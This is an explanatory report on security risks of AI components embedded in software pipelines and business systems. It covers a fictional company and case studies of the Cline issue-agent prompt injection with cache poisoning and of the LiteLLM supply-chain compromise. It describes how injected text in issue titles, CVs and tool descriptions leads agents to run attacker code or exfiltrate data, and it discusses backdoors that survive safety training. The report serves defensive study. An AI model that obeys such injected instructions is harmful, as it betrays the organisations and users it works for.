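# Attacks on AI components inside software and business systems, and how their security is assessed

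## What an embedded AI component is and how its security is assessed

An embedded AI component is a model, agent or AI service that works as part of a larger software system or business process. For example, a model that reads each incoming invoice and fills in the payment form is an embedded component, because other software acts on its output. A chatbot that someone opens in a browser to ask for a recipe is a standalone product. Many embedded components are agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. According to Microsoft's (2026) guidance on the tools that agents use, the market research firm IDC estimated that enterprises had 28.6 million active agents in 2025 and projected more than 2.2 billion by 2030. The forecast is uncertain, but few people doubt that the number will grow.

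Placing a model inside a system enlarges the system's attack surface, the set of places where an outsider can influence it. It also blurs the trust boundary, the line between instructions the system may follow and content it should treat only as data. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026.

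### Three components in one company

Tidewell is a fictional company that sells booking software to ferry operators. It publishes part of its code, rents its office software, and uses AI in three places.

The first is its CI/CD pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish software when the code changes. Tidewell keeps its code on GitHub, a hosting site where anybody can report a problem in a public project (an "issue") or propose a change to it (a "pull request"). A language model now reviews each pull request. According to Microsoft's (2026) analysis of AI in GitHub pipelines, such a reviewer reads the changed lines, the title, the description and the comments. A stranger may have written any of these. The reviewer runs on a temporary machine that may also hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys to other companies' services. The simplest reviewers post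 comments, while more advanced ones change files, commit the changes and open their own pull requests.

How much of this a stranger can reach depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the manual for one such reviewer, only people with write access to the project can start the model from an issue or pull request by default, though the owner can relax that rule for named users. The rule restricts who starts the model but not what it reads, and a trusted programmer may well ask it to look at an issue that a stranger wrote. GitHub's own agentic workflows are stricter, giving the agent read-only permissions by default and leaving any writing to a separate job.

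Tidewell's second component is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office suite. It draws on the emails, chats and documents that the employee using it may open. According to Microsoft, it has only that employee's permissions, so the finance director's assistant can reach far more than an intern's. It can draft and send email, create documents and change calendar entries. Microsoft requires a person to start or approve any action that could alter content or send it out. An outsider can put text in front of the assistant with only an employee's email address.

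The third component sorts security alerts. Tidewell's security software raises more alerts than the company's two analysts can read, so an agent reviews them first. Microsoft sells one such agent, which starts automatically whenever a relevant alert appears. For a suspicious email, it reads the message and its metadata, and it has permission to read security data and manage alerts. The agent labels and closes alerts it judges false, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the threat real. An attacker who misleads this agent steals nothing directly, but gets his own phishing email filed as harmless.

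Some alert sorters contain no language model. *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026) separates classical machine learning, such as a fraud detector that takes 47 fixed measurements and returns a probability, from systems in which free text steers the behaviour. Both are open to adversarial inputs, which are built to make a model give a wrong or harmful output. An attacker has to shift the measurements to exploit the fraud detector, but can simply write instructions to exploit a language model.

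### Why a language model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Databases once had a similar problem that engineers solved. Suppose Tidewell's website lets customers look up a booking by surname, and a careless programmer pastes whatever the customer types into a command written in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. A customer can then type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the command with a gap for the surname and passes the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the customer typed as a value to look up, never as part of the command.

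A language model's input is a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, with no such gap. The model computes which token is likely to come next. Tidewell's standing instructions, the employee's question and the email from outside are all in that sequence. Developers can make an attack harder by putting markers around the outside text or by training the model to give priority to the company's instructions. But the markers are also just tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that unusual wording may defeat.

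David C discusses the security consequences in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. His example is a recruiting system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. This is a prompt injection, an adversarial input made of instructions that a language model follows although it should not.

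Experts disagree about whether it helps to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) likens the flaw underlying one to the flaw underlying the other. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he coined the term "prompt injection" because of that resemblance. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a fix like the parameterised query, and he doubts that one will ever exist. He is right on the practical point, since the remedy used for databases does not carry over even though the diagnosis does. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which a program with high privileges uses them on behalf of somebody who has few. The sensible response is then to limit what the model can do. NIST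 likewise describes designs that assume the model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places them in content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a pull request, and NIST notes that the user is often the victim. The indirect form matters more for embedded components, because Tidewell can choose its users but not who writes to them. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into producing something its maker forbids. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the whole subject as something that only embarrasses the model vendor.

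### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an injected instruction could lead to stolen data. An agent is at risk if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can then put an instruction in the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Even the ability to load an image from a web address is a way to send data out, because the agent can put stolen text in the address.

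Tidewell's office assistant has the first two parts of the trifecta, so its safety depends on blocking every route by which data could leave. Requiring approval before it sends email blocks the obvious route; the later cases involving Microsoft 365 Copilot depended on other routes. The code reviewer has all three parts if its machine holds credentials and it can post in public. The alert sorter reads private data and hostile email, but none of the permissions Microsoft lists for it lets it send anything outside the company. It can still close a genuine alert, so passing the trifecta test is some evidence about the risk of data theft but very little about other harm.

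In its analysis of GitHub pipelines, Microsoft recommends a related but broader rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, no AI workflow should combine processing of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The alert sorter breaks this rule because closing an alert is a change.

Some vendors sell filters that try to detect injected instructions. Willison is suspicious of them and argues that a product that catches 95 per cent of attacks would be inadequate by the standards of web security, because an attacker can rephrase and try again.

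### The main routes of attack

Misleading inputs are the cheapest route, since the attacker controls only something that the component will read and needs no foothold in the company.

An attacker can poison training data by adding or altering examples from which a model will learn, sometimes to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses rather than the texts or images themselves. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit security foundation, warns that the content at an address can change after the list is compiled. NIST describes attackers buying expired domains from such a list and putting their own material there. Publishers can defend against this by issuing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each item. A matching hash shows that the item has not changed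 since the publisher recorded it, but the item may already have been malicious at that point. Systems that keep learning in use are exposed for longer. Attackers once sent millions of emails to try to retrain Google's spam filter in their favour.

A third route is a supply-chain compromise, which is an attack on something the target depends on. An AI component can depend on ready-made models, datasets, plug-ins and skills as well as ordinary software libraries. (A skill is a package of instructions and files that an agent loads to learn a task.) If Tidewell downloads a model that contains a backdoor, training the model further on its own alerts may not remove it. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both further training by the user and extra safety training.

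The last route is to steal an embedded component's access tokens. These are stored credentials that let one service act in another without a new login, often under a common standard called OAuth. Anyone who steals a token can do what the component could do, from anywhere, without prompt injection or any other attack on the model. Tokens can also remain valid after the component is removed. According to Anthropic's manual, deleting a stored key from a GitHub project does not invalidate it, so the key may still work after a company removes its AI reviewer.

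### The ordinary forms of assessment

Companies had ways of checking their systems long before they put language models in them, and they mostly apply the same ones now.

| Form | What it examines | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The design: what is worth protecting, who might attack it, and where trust boundaries lie | During design, and after major changes |
| Vulnerability scan | Code, packages and machines, which a tool compares with known flaws | At each build, or on a schedule |
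| Penetration test | An agreed part of a working system, which skilled testers try to break into | Before launch, then at intervals |
| Red-team exercise | Whether a team playing a realistic attacker can reach a goal, by any permitted route; for AI, also whether testers can make a model misbehave | Before a major release, or occasionally |
| Vendor questionnaire | A supplier's written answers about its own security | Before purchase, and often at renewal |
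| Audit | Evidence that the company's controls exist and work, measured against a written standard | Often yearly, for a stated date or period |

Each of these methods can be done well and still miss the part of an AI component that matters. A scan of Tidewell's code reviewer will find a library with a published flaw, but it won't flag a pull request description, because the description is only text. The scan also won't reliably find a backdoor inside a model. NIST considers scans of model files useful against some supply-chain risks but says that poisoned models require new methods.

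A penetration test can miss attacks that enter through parts of a system outside its scope. Bahmad, who manages such tests at the security firm NVISO, describes an imagined support chatbot that looks up company documents before it answers. Its makers attack the chat box thoroughly, scan the replies for secrets, and find no problems. An attacker with write access to the document store then adds a page containing hidden instructions, which the chatbot retrieves when answering an ordinary question. The tests missed this weakness because the test plan did not include the retrieved documents.

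Customers see even less of a rented service. Tidewell cannot inspect Copilot's code, so it relies on what the supplier provides. Microsoft reports that, in addition to its own red-teaming, it hired an outside firm, Casaba Security, to test nine Copilot implementations for common language-model flaws and traditional security flaws, and that it fixed what the testers found. Customers can also download an outside assessment report. This evidence is much more than a questionnaire offers, but it covers the product only as it was when tested.

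Any of the six forms, done once, is a point-in-time assessment, which describes the system as it was when examined. Continuous assessment repeats testing and monitoring on a schedule or whenever the system, its inputs or the known attacks change. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, places evaluation and red-teaming in all four stages of a system's life (design, development, deployment and operation). A separate section covers how often laws and standards require reassessment.

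### When a correct assessment stops being true

Bahmad's chatbot team was wrong from the first day, but a correct assessment can also become outdated when a component changes. Microsoft's guidance on agents' tools gives an illustrative case in which a finance team connects its agent to an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. The service's owner within the team approves it. Later, a developer at the company that provides the service rewrites the tool's description, which the agent reads to decide when and how to call the tool, and hides in it an instruction to send along recent unpaid invoices. The tool's name stays the same. In some configurations the new description goes live without a new review, and the agent starts sending the invoices while handling routine questions. Nobody in the scenario had done a separate security review at the start, but even a thorough one would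 have found nothing wrong with the tool at that point.

Tidewell's components can change in similar ways. Microsoft expects its alert sorter to handle more types of alert over time, and analysts can store corrections in its memory that influence later verdicts. The app behind Anthropic's reviewer may ask for wider permissions after installation, although the account owner must approve them. Attackers may also improve while the system stays the same. NIST writes that evaluations measure a model's vulnerabilities "at a particular moment in time", and that new attacks, further data or greater capabilities may alter the result.

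The ten cases below date from 2019 to December 2026 and include incidents, experiments and a set of rules. The questions for each case are what the attacker controlled, what an assessment could have found, and when its findings stopped being true. Together, the cases help show which changes make a previously correct assessment wrong.

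## Cline: an issue-sorting agent that led to a tampered release

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that most people install as a code editor extension. The company behind it, also called Cline, had recently celebrated 5 million installs when these events took place. It also publishes a command-line version on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to their GitHub project to read each new issue and write a first reply. On 17 February 2026, an unknown party published a tampered version of the command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, an unrequested AI agent.

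The two main accounts are Cline's *Post-mortem* and *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the flaw. Cline and Khan agree on how the attack worked. They and the outsiders who investigated agree less about who took the publishing credential and when.

### From an issue title to a shell

The agent ran as a GitHub job, a series of automated steps on a temporary machine. It was built on Anthropic's Claude Code action. According to the action's manual, only people with write access can start it by default. Cline turned that restriction off because the agent was meant to answer strangers, so anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

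The job's configuration inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt, next to the lines describing Claude as the project's first responder. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error report but contained an instruction to install a helper tool before continuing to sort issues. The agent could install the tool because Cline had given it a shell, along with tools for editing files and fetching web pages.

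An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation, so the attacker's code did not have to appear in the issue title or anything else Claude read. Claude only had to agree to an installation that looked routine. The package also seemed to come from Cline itself because of its address. On GitHub, anyone can make a personal copy of a public project (a "fork"), and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that people can also reach changes in the fork through the original project's address.

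Khan tried this on a copy of the project, with his own Anthropic key, and Claude ran his code every time. He doesn't say how many times he tried, so his result shows that the attack was easy but not how often it would work. The GitInject experiments, covered in their own section, test such agents systematically.

### Why the sorting job looked harmless

A reviewer looking at this job alone might have assumed that any stranger could run any command on its machine. Even then, the job's GitHub token could only read the code, which was public anyway, and write to issues. It could not change the code, and GitHub discarded the machine after each run. The only valuable secret obviously within reach was the key used to pay for Claude. The reviewer would have listed a stolen key, a bill for its use and some vandalised issues. Applying Willison's trifecta or the Agents Rule of Two would have shown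 that the job was risky, but the reviewer would still have expected the same small loss.

Khan had once made this mistake. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), he recalls building a scanner to find projects that run strangers' code and counting a job with a read-only token and no secrets as a false positive. He then found that such a job could reach other jobs through the build cache.

### The shared build cache

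A job that builds software needs many libraries, and downloading them on every run is slow. A build cache lets the job store them under a label called a key, and the next job that looks up that key gets the stored copy.

On GitHub, all jobs that ran on a project's default branch (the main line of its code) shared one cache, and each could write to it, even if it had no use for caching. GitHub later acknowledged, in a post asking users how to redesign the system, that it automatically gave every job a cache credential, whatever permissions the job's file listed. The sorting job's file did not mention a cache, so a reviewer could not tell from the file alone that the job had access to one.

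At about 2 a.m. UTC, Cline's nightly release job built a preview version of the software from libraries stored in the cache and published it. Anyone who replaced those libraries could run code inside the release job.

An attacker with a shell in the sorting job could not directly replace the cached libraries, because a job cannot overwrite a cache entry and the sorting job lacked permission to delete one. But each project had 10 gigabytes of cache by default, and GitHub deleted the least recently used entries when a project exceeded that limit. The attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real libraries, then store his own under the same key.

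This had recently become much easier. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared the excess once every 24 hours. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced hourly clearing from that month. Khan and Cline both describe the clearing as immediate, but GitHub described it only as automatic when it announced larger caches on 20 November (GitHub, 2025). A single job can wait out even an hour. In December, Khan added the whole technique to Cacheract, his publicly available tool for demonstrating cache attacks.

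The release job held three publishing credentials, one for npm and one for each of two editor-extension stores. All three could publish full releases, although they appeared to be for preview versions only. The stores tie a credential to a publisher rather than to a particular extension, npm ties it to a package, and Cline published its previews and full releases under the same identity and package name. Cline had configured its full-release job not to use the cache and required a maintainer's approval for full releases, but neither precaution applied to someone who used the credentials to publish from their own computer.

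### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email to Cline's security address. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January, to its chief executive on 18 January, and to the security address again on 7 February. He received a ticket number in response to the last message. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the AI jobs within 30 minutes. The company later told him that its response time had been unacceptable.

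By then someone else had probably used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an AI tool to help search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. The account that opened it had a name like that of GitHub's own automation, but with a lower-case L in place of an i. The issue's title closely followed Khan's test. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error".

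Khan had run his tests on a copy of the project to avoid touching the real one, but the copy was public, and his test issues had been visible since 2 January. Bargury thinks the attacker found them by watching Khan's activity on GitHub. Khan had been checking Cline's logs for signs of trouble, and between 31 January and 3 February he saw nightly release runs fail in a way that is typical of Cacheract and otherwise very rare.

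### The token that survived the clean-up

On 9 February, Cline began rotating its credentials (issuing new ones and cancelling the old), the usual remedy after a suspected theft. It replaced the two extension-store credentials correctly, according to its post-mortem, but on npm it deleted the wrong token. It then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which listed no active tokens because the exposed one did not appear there.

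The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have credentials that still worked for npm and OpenVSX, one of the extension stores. He forwarded the claim to Cline. On 11 February Cline replied that it had revoked every old token. It said it had also audited all releases since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, and found no unauthorised releases.

The audit was right about the releases, but it only checked whether anyone had used a stolen token. Trying the old token would have shown whether it still worked, which was the concern in the email. Cline now requires staff to test the credential itself after a rotation. This is the most useful lesson in its post-mortem, and it takes little effort to copy.

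Accounts of 11 February differ. Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, lists a second rotation on that date. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), from the security start-up grith, reports that Cline discovered its error and corrected it that day. The correction cannot have covered the npm token, because Cline told Khan on 17 February that someone had just used the token, exposed since the first clean-up, to publish the tampered version.

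That happened at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. The only changes to the package were a new version number and one added line, which made npm install OpenClaw as well. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can have wide access to files and the shell. Cline's program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release.

A monitoring service run by the security firm StepSecurity flagged the new version 14 minutes after it appeared. According to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), the tampered version stood out because it came from an ordinary user account and lacked a signed record of where it was built. Earlier releases had that record and came from Cline's automated pipeline through "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts a short-lived proof of identity from the pipeline instead of a stored token. Cline released a clean version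 at 11:23 a.m. and marked the tampered one as deprecated a few minutes later.

By then, Cline may no longer have needed the stolen token to publish releases. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers from npm's records that Cline had adopted trusted publishing but had left the older, token-based route open, although npm recommends restricting it. The registry data that Likhith and Plate reproduce suggests that Cline was using signed build records at the time, though Grith's team writes that it was not.

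### How the token was taken, and how many machines were affected

The Hacker News (2026) reports as fact that the attacker stole the token by the route Khan described, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Cline explains in detail how an attacker could have taken the token but does not say that this one did. Bargury is highly confident that the account from 28 January both stole the token and published the package. His working notes, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), still leave open whether that account published the package, since a third person might have obtained the token and used it.

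The tampered release came eight days after Khan's disclosure, which is when Snyk dates the exploitation, but the token was very probably stolen earlier. Cline removed the sorting job within half an hour of the disclosure and took the cache out of its publishing jobs the same day, which left almost no time to steal anything by the route Khan disclosed. The January issue, the odd failures in the nightly runs and the email of 10 February also suggest an earlier theft. Khan's route is by far the most likely explanation, though no published log shows the token leaving the release job.

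The motive is harder to judge. Bargury notes that a day earlier the same account had attacked a test project belonging to the software company New Relic, and he thinks the account's owner was a bug hunter showing off. The payload was harmless, which is consistent with his view.

The figure of 4,000 victims began as Likhith's report of approximately 4,000 downloads. The headline on grith's post changed this to 4,000 developer machines, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) referred to 4,000 installations. Downloads don't reliably measure the number of machines, because build servers and copies of the registry also download packages, and one computer may download a package several times. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline's package for the 30 days up to 17 February, which is about 14,000 a day or 4,700 in eight hours, so 4,000 is roughly what ordinary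 traffic would produce. Microsoft's threat intelligence team, quoted by The Hacker News, saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Some machines were certainly affected, but nobody has published a count.

The harm is also disputed. Likhith calls OpenClaw a dangerous payload because it installs a background service that survives a restart and can run commands. Plate found that this installation neither set up nor started the service, and he thought the attack was more like a prank. His account is more persuasive because he describes what the tampered package did, while Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do once someone has set it up. Still, the same added line could have fetched a program that stole passwords.

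### What a review in December could have found

| Weakness | Could a review on 21 December have found it? | Where the reviewer had to look |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Yes | The new job's file |
| The agent had a shell | Yes | The new job's file |
| The sorting and release jobs shared a cache | Yes, if the reviewer knew GitHub's cache rules | The release job's file |
| Preview credentials could publish full releases | Yes | The registries' rules on tokens |
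| Token-based publishing was still open on npm | Yes, if Cline had already adopted trusted publishing | The package's settings on npm |
| Nobody answered security reports | Probably, by sending one | Cline's inbox |
| A working attack was on public view | No, it appeared on 2 January | Khan's test project |
| The exposed npm token survived rotation | No, the mistake came on 9 February | The token itself |

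Cline should have caught the first two weaknesses, because others had already warned about them publicly. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), part of the documentation for its action, had marked the open-to-everyone setting "RISKY" a month before Cline made its change. Daelman (2025), in *PromptPwnd*, called the setting "extremely dangerous" and described the same pattern in other companies' projects, including a Google one whose agent also sorted issues. His firm, Aikido Security, released free rules that let a scanner find the pattern. BeyondMachines' *PromptPwnd* (2025), an advisory about his findings, is dated 6 December, so his warning was public at least two weeks before Cline's change. Cline now writes that giving a model a shell in a job open to everyone amounts to giving one to every GitHub user.

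A hurried reviewer might still have accepted the setting, because Anthropic allowed it for jobs with "extremely limited permissions", such as labelling issues, and Cline's job could have seemed to qualify if the reviewer looked only at the GitHub token. Anthropic had not followed its own warning very closely either. According to *Claude Code Action Hijack* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026), Anthropic's example of an issue-sorting job used the same setting, and other projects copied it.

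Khan had published the cache technique in May 2024, and GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, the reference for its code scanner, describes the same steps, including overflowing the cache. But finding the weakness required a better reviewer, or at least a broader brief, because a review limited to the new file would have missed it. The reviewer had to build a threat model of the whole pipeline, which meant asking what else ran on the default branch, opening the release job's file, and noticing that the job took its libraries from a cache the sorting job could write to.

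Cline's failure to answer the reports was a separate problem. Khan points out that Cline advertised compliance with SOC 2, a widely used standard for auditing how service companies protect data, and that one might expect such a company to monitor its security inbox. But an auditor can confirm that a reporting address exists without establishing that anyone reads the reports.

Some of the risk appeared without any change to the release job. In October 2025, there was no issue-sorting agent and GitHub still cleared caches once a day. If only trusted people could start the other jobs on the default branch, a tester examining the release job then could reasonably have rated cache poisoning unlikely. In November GitHub began clearing caches faster, and in December Cline added the agent, which let strangers run shell commands in a neighbouring job. These changes made the October rating wrong.

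Other problems were present in December but unknown. Even if Cline had kept the default rule on who may start the agent, outsiders might still have got in. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) disclosed a flaw in the action that put any project using it at risk. The permission check let through every account whose name ended in a tag reserved for automated apps, and anyone can register an app (Vazquez-Elsayed). RyotaK reported the flaw in January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within four days.

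Removing the shell would not have fully solved the problem either. Khan advised Cline to limit the agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. Microsoft later found that the action hid secrets from shell commands but not from its file-reading tool, which could read the Anthropic key out of the running process. Anthropic has since blocked this. Under Khan's restriction, an attacker might still have stolen that key, but would have found it much harder to reach the cache and, through it, the publishing credentials.

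Cline abandoned the sorting agent, removed caches from every job that handles publishing credentials, and disabled token-based publishing on npm. Other projects kept the shared cache. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* describes how attackers used one in May 2026 against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, whose developers had left a comment in the job's file explaining how they separated trusted steps from untrusted ones. The following month, GitHub changed the default. Under its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that an outsider can start may still read the default branch's cache but can no longer write to it. The rule covers jobs that start when a stranger opens an issue, as Cline's did.

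## LiteLLM: a poisoned AI library that arrived through a security scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program call more than 100 language models from many companies using one request format. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own format. With LiteLLM, a programmer writes every request in OpenAI's format, and the library translates it for the chosen model. If Tidewell's alert sorter ran on LiteLLM, the company could switch to a cheaper model by changing a line or two.

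The library needs a key for each provider it calls. Many companies run it as a gateway, a central server through which their other software reaches the models, and the gateway then stores the keys for all of that software. The server may also hold cloud credentials, and a build machine that installs LiteLLM may hold tokens for publishing software.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They used a stolen publishing token, as in the Cline case, but got it without manipulating a model.

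### From Trivy to the publishing token

Trivy is an open-source tool that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run it automatically in their pipelines, often on machines that hold secrets. According to Akamai (2026), a group known as TeamPCP stole an access token from the Trivy project through a badly configured GitHub job that strangers could exploit with a pull request. About three weeks later, on 19 March, the group used the token to publish a malicious Trivy release. It also altered the GitHub action that many projects use to run the scanner, redirecting 76 of its 77 version tags to malicious code. A tag is a label for one state of the code, and whoever controls the project can move it. Projects that requested an older version by one of these tags therefore got the malicious code too.

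LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), names three weaknesses that exposed the publishing token: the pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to Docker registries. The Trivy step could therefore read the publishing credentials, although it only needed to scan the code.

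Accounts differ on where the theft happened. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) places it on a GitHub machine, but Dholakia and Jaff write that everything ran on CircleCI, a competing service. LiteLLM is in a better position to know, and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) also credits a researcher with tracing the attack through the CircleCI pipeline. If that is right, the altered GitHub tags probably played no part, and LiteLLM downloaded the malicious scanner as the newest version. LiteLLM describes this chain of events as its current understanding.

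A reviewer on 18 March could have found all three weaknesses in the pipeline, but Trivy's latest release was still genuine then. The reviewer might even have given LiteLLM credit for running a scanner.

The attackers uploaded built, malicious packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code. Anyone who reviewed the code on GitHub that morning would have found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, warns that the package a project distributes can differ from the code it displays.

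### Two versions and an accidental crash

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. The attackers had hidden their code in the file that runs the gateway, and the code started when a program loaded that file. Someone who used LiteLLM only to call a model from a script might not have triggered it.

Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a type of file that Python reads every time it starts. Such files mainly tell Python where to find packages, but they can also contain code. The malware now ran alongside any Python program on the machine, including the package installer. Corgea (2026), a code-security firm, points out that it could run even on systems that never used LiteLLM.

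Both versions searched for passwords and keys. The official advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), lists SSH keys, credentials for code and Docker repositories, Kubernetes tokens, database settings, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware also queried cloud services for whatever access the machine had. It encrypted the results and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Snyk found that this address had been registered the day before.

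It then installed a background program disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", which checked another server every five minutes for more code to run. On Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, it tried to put that program on every machine in the cluster. Removing the package therefore did not necessarily end the attacker's access.

The installer's integrity check did not catch the poisoned library. It compares a downloaded file with the fingerprint that PyPI lists for it, and the two matched because the attackers had published with genuine credentials.

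The malware was discovered because it had a bug. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, an AI research company, was testing a plug-in for the AI code editor Cursor. The plug-in depended on LiteLLM, so his computer fetched the new version. According to Snyk, the malware launched a second Python process, which read the startup file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. McMahon traced the crash to LiteLLM and opened a public report at 11:48. The attackers flooded the discussion with 88 comments in 102 seconds and closed it from a maintainer's account, but by then the news was on other forums. The theft might have continued for much longer if the attackers had stopped at version 1.82.7 or tested 1.82.8 properly.

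### How long the versions were live, and how many people they reached

Sources differ on how long PyPI took to quarantine the packages and so block new installations. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives "about 40 minutes", while Snyk gives approximately three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a total of 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first report arriving 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

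PyPI's figure is the best one, since PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. Snyk's is close and appears to use a slightly later estimate of when the quarantine began. If PyPI's times are correct, LiteLLM's figure of forty minutes cannot be, because the quarantine would have begun before anyone had reported a problem. It was probably an early estimate that LiteLLM never corrected. LiteLLM published it within days, before PyPI released its measurements, and news reports were still repeating it in August. LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice, telling anyone who had installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

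The download count also depends on the window used. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites 46,996 downloads of the two versions in a 46-minute window, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period. As with Cline, neither figure shows how many machines were affected.

In August, the threat-intelligence company CloudSEK (2026) published much larger numbers, announcing that the LiteLLM incident had potentially affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. But in *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026), The Hacker News describes the 434,000 as files the attackers had captured, and warns that CloudSEK's totals are not a count of victims. StepSecurity, whose monitoring had caught the tampered Cline release, counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations.

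These August figures cover TeamPCP's wider campaign. According to Corgea, StepSecurity's count runs from 19 to 24 March, so it starts five days before the first poisoned LiteLLM release and includes thefts through Trivy. Another security firm, SOCRadar, thinks many of the named organisations lost their data at that earlier stage. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many organisations installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. An organisation that finds itself in the data should change its credentials, whichever tool leaked them.

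### Why the Docker image escaped, and the cost of pinning

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs to run, escaped the March attack. LiteLLM credits version pinning, which means specifying the exact version of each dependency so that new releases are not installed automatically. The image was built this way and did not use the tampered packages. Luck may also have helped. The pipeline that leaked the PyPI token also held the credentials for publishing Docker images, but nobody has reported that the attackers used them in March.

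Few other projects had the same protection. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM. Of these, 1,671 set no version, and only 283 had limits that excluded the bad releases. PyPI compared downloads during the attack with normal traffic and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took the newest version available.

PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the version and fingerprint of every package an application uses, including indirect dependencies. Checking against this fingerprint gives better protection than the installer's ordinary check because the developer recorded it before the attack. For tools that run from GitHub, PyPI advises pinning to the identifier of an exact change in the code. Unlike Trivy's tags, which the attackers could move, such an identifier always refers to the same code.

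Pinning a version also blocks security fixes. In March, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it could confirm a clean release. It then hired a security firm to audit the gateway and invited reports from other researchers. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) disclosed several flaws found as a result, one of them critical, all fixed in version 1.83.0. Version 1.82.6 was free of TeamPCP's malware but still had those flaws, so a company that pinned it in March and never updated remained exposed to them. Old versions are still being downloaded. pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026) shows 8.9 million downloads of version 1.83.10 in the latest quarter, although the newest release is 1.108.26.

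Waiting to install patches is also becoming more dangerous. In October, LiteLLM (2026) warned that attackers with AI agents can immediately use a public patch to work out how to attack users who haven't installed it. The company is setting up a private registry to give some users early access to the most serious fixes.

A cooldown is a reasonable compromise. The installer ignores any release younger than, say, three days, which would have kept out both March versions. PyPI suggests combining a cooldown with a scanner that identifies urgent fixes, and two popular update tools already let security updates skip the wait. But cooldowns depend on somebody else installing the new release and noticing a problem, as McMahon did.

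### The second compromise, in October

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline, adopted short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its Docker images. On 21 October 2026, the improved pipeline built, signed and published a malicious release, version 1.107.0.

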